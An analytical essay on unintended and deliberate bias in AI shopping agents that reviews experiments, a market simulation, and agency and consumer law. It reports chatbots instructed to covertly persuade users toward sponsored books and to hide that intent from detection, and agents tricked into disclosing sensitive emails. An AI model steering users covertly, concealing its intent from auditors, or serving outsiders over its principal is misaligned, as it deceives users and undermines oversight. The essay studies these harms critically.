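Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran the steering themselves, so there was no doubt that it was intended. They had 2,012 American eBook readers choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The system randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so sponsorship did not depend on quality or fame. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

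The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book (20% would be expected by chance) and how well they detected the promotion. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
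| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The paper's headline result is that persuasion nearly tripled the rate on the search page. The second and third rows give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the instruction to persuade, which added 34 points.

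Only 22.3% of the people in the third group reported any bias, although those who did usually named the right book. Labels and an upfront warning lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points. This drop was not statistically significant, but the standard errors are compatible with one of about 12 points. The labelled group also took part in a separate study two weeks later. So labels clearly didn't solve the problem, but they may have helped somewhat.

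Without the instruction to persuade, the models described sponsored and other books in almost the same language. With it, they wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book on average and often added caveats about the alternatives. When the models were also told to hide their intent, the difference in length fell to 29 words. An auditor who compares descriptions would therefore find the bias harder to detect when an operator has told the models to hide it.

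It is less clear that participants were worse off. Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 in place of the book, and 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs was about 5 percentage points lower in each persuasion group. But with about 400 people per group, the test could easily miss a real difference of several points. Participants also didn't have to pay for the book, and someone spending $800 on a laptop might resist persuasion more, or regret the purchase more.

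Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured the top row of the mock shop though nobody had told it to, so a large bias is not in itself a sign of intent.

### A bias that somebody finds and keeps

Accident and design can also overlap. A shop might discover through routine testing that AI agents buy more from the top of the page, and start selling those places to the highest bidder. It would then be profiting from a bias it did not create. Sellers can also profit from agents' biases by changing their product titles, as the rewritten listings in the mock shop showed.

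Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulates such a market, in which the shoppers are the principals. It has one platform, six sellers and one AI agent that buys for everybody. The best product has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, so it leaves the shopper a surplus of 0.41. The worst has a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32, so the shopper loses 0.12. The agent gives each product i a score based on its quality q, its price p and a bias term B:

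U(i) = 0.15 q(i) − 0.30 p(i) + B(i)

A place in the top three adds 0.9 to B, first place adds another 0.4, and a badge adds 1.2. Manipulative wording adds as much as 1.5, but less in places the agent tends to overlook. A higher score makes a purchase more likely, under the same logit formula as in the mock shop.

The platform decides how much sellers' payments count in the ranking, which product gets the badge, and whether to show a decoy that makes another product look better. It earns a share of what the winning seller bid. Each seller decides how much to bid and how aggressively to write. The platform and the sellers all learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, mostly repeating whatever has earned them the most. Affonso averaged the results of 100 runs.

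| Who learns | Shopper's surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, with ranking by quality | 0.303 | – |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When only the sellers learn, shoppers gain, because better sellers earn more per sale and can spend more on their descriptions. Adding the two separate effects predicts a loss of 17.4%, so Affonso attributes the other 19.7 points to the two strategies reinforcing each other. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion, vertical because the platform and the sellers are at different levels of the market, and tacit because they never make the agreement normally needed to establish collusion under competition law.

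That 19.7-point figure is doubtful. In the platform-only runs, the sellers always bid zero. The platform's profit is a fraction of the winning bid, so it earned nothing however it ranked the sellers and had no profit signal to learn from. The 27% loss in those runs must come from arbitrary choices. If the platform had kept ranking by quality, its separate effect would have been zero and the interaction would have been 46.7 points. The overall 37.1% loss does not depend on this split.

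The loss also depends on an extreme ranking rule. When Affonso fixed the weight of payments at two-thirds or less, the sellers' learning still helped shoppers by 7% to 9%. It harmed them only when the platform ignored quality altogether, cutting their surplus by 69%.

Another problem is that the simulated agent gives little weight to quality. With all its biases removed, it would choose almost at random, and shoppers' surplus would be about 0.14, judging by the published numbers, which is lower than the 0.191 they got when everyone was exploiting the biases. In the fair market, the bias towards the top of the page helps shoppers because the platform puts the best products there. Affonso suggests that fixing position bias alone would remove nearly 80% of the harm, but in this model it could leave shoppers worse off unless the agent also learned to judge quality. Real agents already do so to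 some extent. By Allouah and colleagues' coefficients, a rating a quarter of a star higher offset Claude Sonnet 4's preference for the top row.

The simulated agent's biases also never change, whereas Gemini's position effect grew within weeks. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to how much shoppers lose, but it illustrates how a platform that only pursues revenue can come to exploit a bias nobody there knows about.

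An operator can no longer claim ignorance once someone has shown it the bias. An investigator needs to know when the operator found out, what a repair would have cost, and who gained in the meantime. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of noticing the problem. A company that kept such a version for a year because people used it more would be much closer to deliberate steering, even if the original cause was the same.

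### Is an unintended bias disloyal or careless?

American law already has rules for people who act on behalf of others. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of those rules, includes a duty of loyalty and a duty of care. The duty of loyalty requires an agent to put the interests of the principal, the person it acts for, ahead of its own and to take no secret commission. The duty of care requires the competence and diligence normal for agents in similar circumstances, or more if the agent claims special skill.

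A human shopping assistant who kept buying from the third column would gain nothing by it, so we would call the assistant incompetent rather than disloyal. Most unintended bias is like this. *Agents Aren't Agents* similarly treats misread instructions and invented facts as failures of care, and a provider's pursuit of its own business interests as disloyalty.

Agents must also stay within their instructions, though they may fill gaps reasonably. In an example from Desai and Riedl, an employer tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although others would have charged $100 or $75. This is probably within the assistant's authority, because the employer stressed urgency and set no price limit. A request for the cheapest flight leaves no gap about price, so an agent that buys a more expensive ticket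 has exceeded its instructions, even if it judges that the seat would suit the traveller better.

Cheong and colleagues take a broader view of loyalty, arguing that technical limitations can produce disloyal behaviour without any selfish motive. They cite agents that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive data after an outsider made the request sound urgent. The outsider benefited at the owner's expense, just as if the agent had taken a bribe. An accidental tilt towards seller A is disloyal if loyalty depends on whose interests a choice served, but only careless if disloyalty requires a conflict of interest.

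The narrower reading fits the purpose of the duty better, since the duty exists to control temptation and software feels none. But the provider can be tempted, because the accidental tilt towards A might also earn it a commission. A human agent who kept such a commission secret would be disloyal, even if money had no part in causing the tilt. If the provider discovers the tilt and leaves it in place for the income, it has the conflict of interest that the duty is meant to prevent. A failure of care can therefore become a breach of loyalty without any change to the software.

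The duty of care is hard to apply to AI agents because, as Cheong and colleagues note, there is no professional standard for them to meet. A court can ask what a competent estate agent would have done, but it would find it harder to decide how many tests for position effects a competent developer would run. Desai and Riedl suggest that agreed benchmarks could fill this gap, and that a law might protect companies that can show they followed best practice.

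### Can agency law govern software?

Desai and Riedl apply agency law to AI only by analogy, because software can't consent to act for someone and isn't influenced by the threat of a lawsuit. They also worry that companies would escape responsibility if the law treated software as an agent in its own right. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

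Desai and Riedl would instead have developers use agency law as a list of problems to solve. Companies already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and they would also train them to be loyal to the user and to tell others that they are AI agents acting for someone. They also want agents to explain a planned purchase before making it, so that the user can object. An explanation might have helped the traveller if it had mentioned the cheaper ticket. But as they acknowledge, an explanation may not match how the model chose, and training for loyalty can't remove a bias that the developer hasn't noticed.

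Other scholars doubt that even the analogy works. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but Cheong and colleagues point out that the model's trainer, its host, the application's developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. Providers can also narrow their duties through terms of service that few people read. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that if anyone is the legal agent, it must be the company providing the service, which would be fully responsible for what the software does. But it argues that liability probably wouldn't be enough to make the software loyal, because even a well-meaning provider can't fully control a large model.

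The number of companies involved may matter less to users if the law lets them claim against the company they dealt with and leaves that company to recover the money from its suppliers.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls on Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers. It argues that judges are unlikely to do so under existing agency law. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, and prevent it from steering users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the user. They would need users' consent before using their data for anything except the user's task and, in sensitive fields, before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions. The duty would initially cover fields such as health care and finance.

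An agent that favoured the third column could satisfy all of these obligations, because they mainly address conflicts of interest. The rule on steering might cover an accidental preference for the company's own products, since it applies to what the agent does, regardless of why. Two other proposals in the brief would reach further. One would require companies to tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, when an agent departs from a user's instructions in a major and harmful way. The other would limit agents to the data that a task requires, which might have kept tax documents out of a search for flights.

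Genasci Smith and colleagues don't expect private lawsuits to be enough, because users can't see the steering and each of them loses little. If a million users lose $5 each, the total is $5 million, but none of them has much reason to sue.

Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* places the duty on a trusted organisation that operates the agent. Unlike software, an organisation can agree to act for someone, which avoids the problem of consent. Consumer Reports is developing consumer agents, so it has a stake in the idea. An operator that takes no commissions would have less reason to keep a bias, but its agent would still have any bias present in the underlying model.

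### Rules that do not require proof of intent

Users may have a claim under consumer law even if nobody meant to mislead them. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The company's purpose is not part of this test. A hidden bias would be hard for users to avoid, but the FTC would still have to show that the injury was substantial and that the agent's convenience did not outweigh it. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the FTC's AI cases have so far concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer". In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC) allows courts or authorities to stop an unfair practice without proof of intent or negligence.

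Discrimination law can also apply without intent, but it protects the people affected, who may not be the algorithm's principal. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act prohibits hiring practices that disproportionately exclude people of one race or sex, unless the employer shows that they are job-related and necessary for the business. An employer that used a biased screening model could therefore be liable to rejected applicants, and could also lose good candidates. The EU's Race Equality Directive (2000/43/EC) has a similar rule on indirect discrimination that also covers goods and services. Neither law lists wealth as a protected trait, so a rich traveller who was sold an expensive ticket would have to rely on other rules.

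New American rules on AI are unsettled. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that Colorado repealed its broad AI law in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one. They also quote a draft bill by Senator Mark Warner that would prohibit agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment. As quoted, the ban depends on who gains and who loses, so it could cover an accidental bias that profited the provider, but not one that benefited nobody.

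Article 10 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The examination must pay particular attention to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, such as a recommender that learns from clicks on its own recommendations. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative. These requirements apply whether or not anyone intended the bias.

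These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An assistant that books flights or buys staplers is not on the list, so Article 10 would not require its provider to look for the biases described here.
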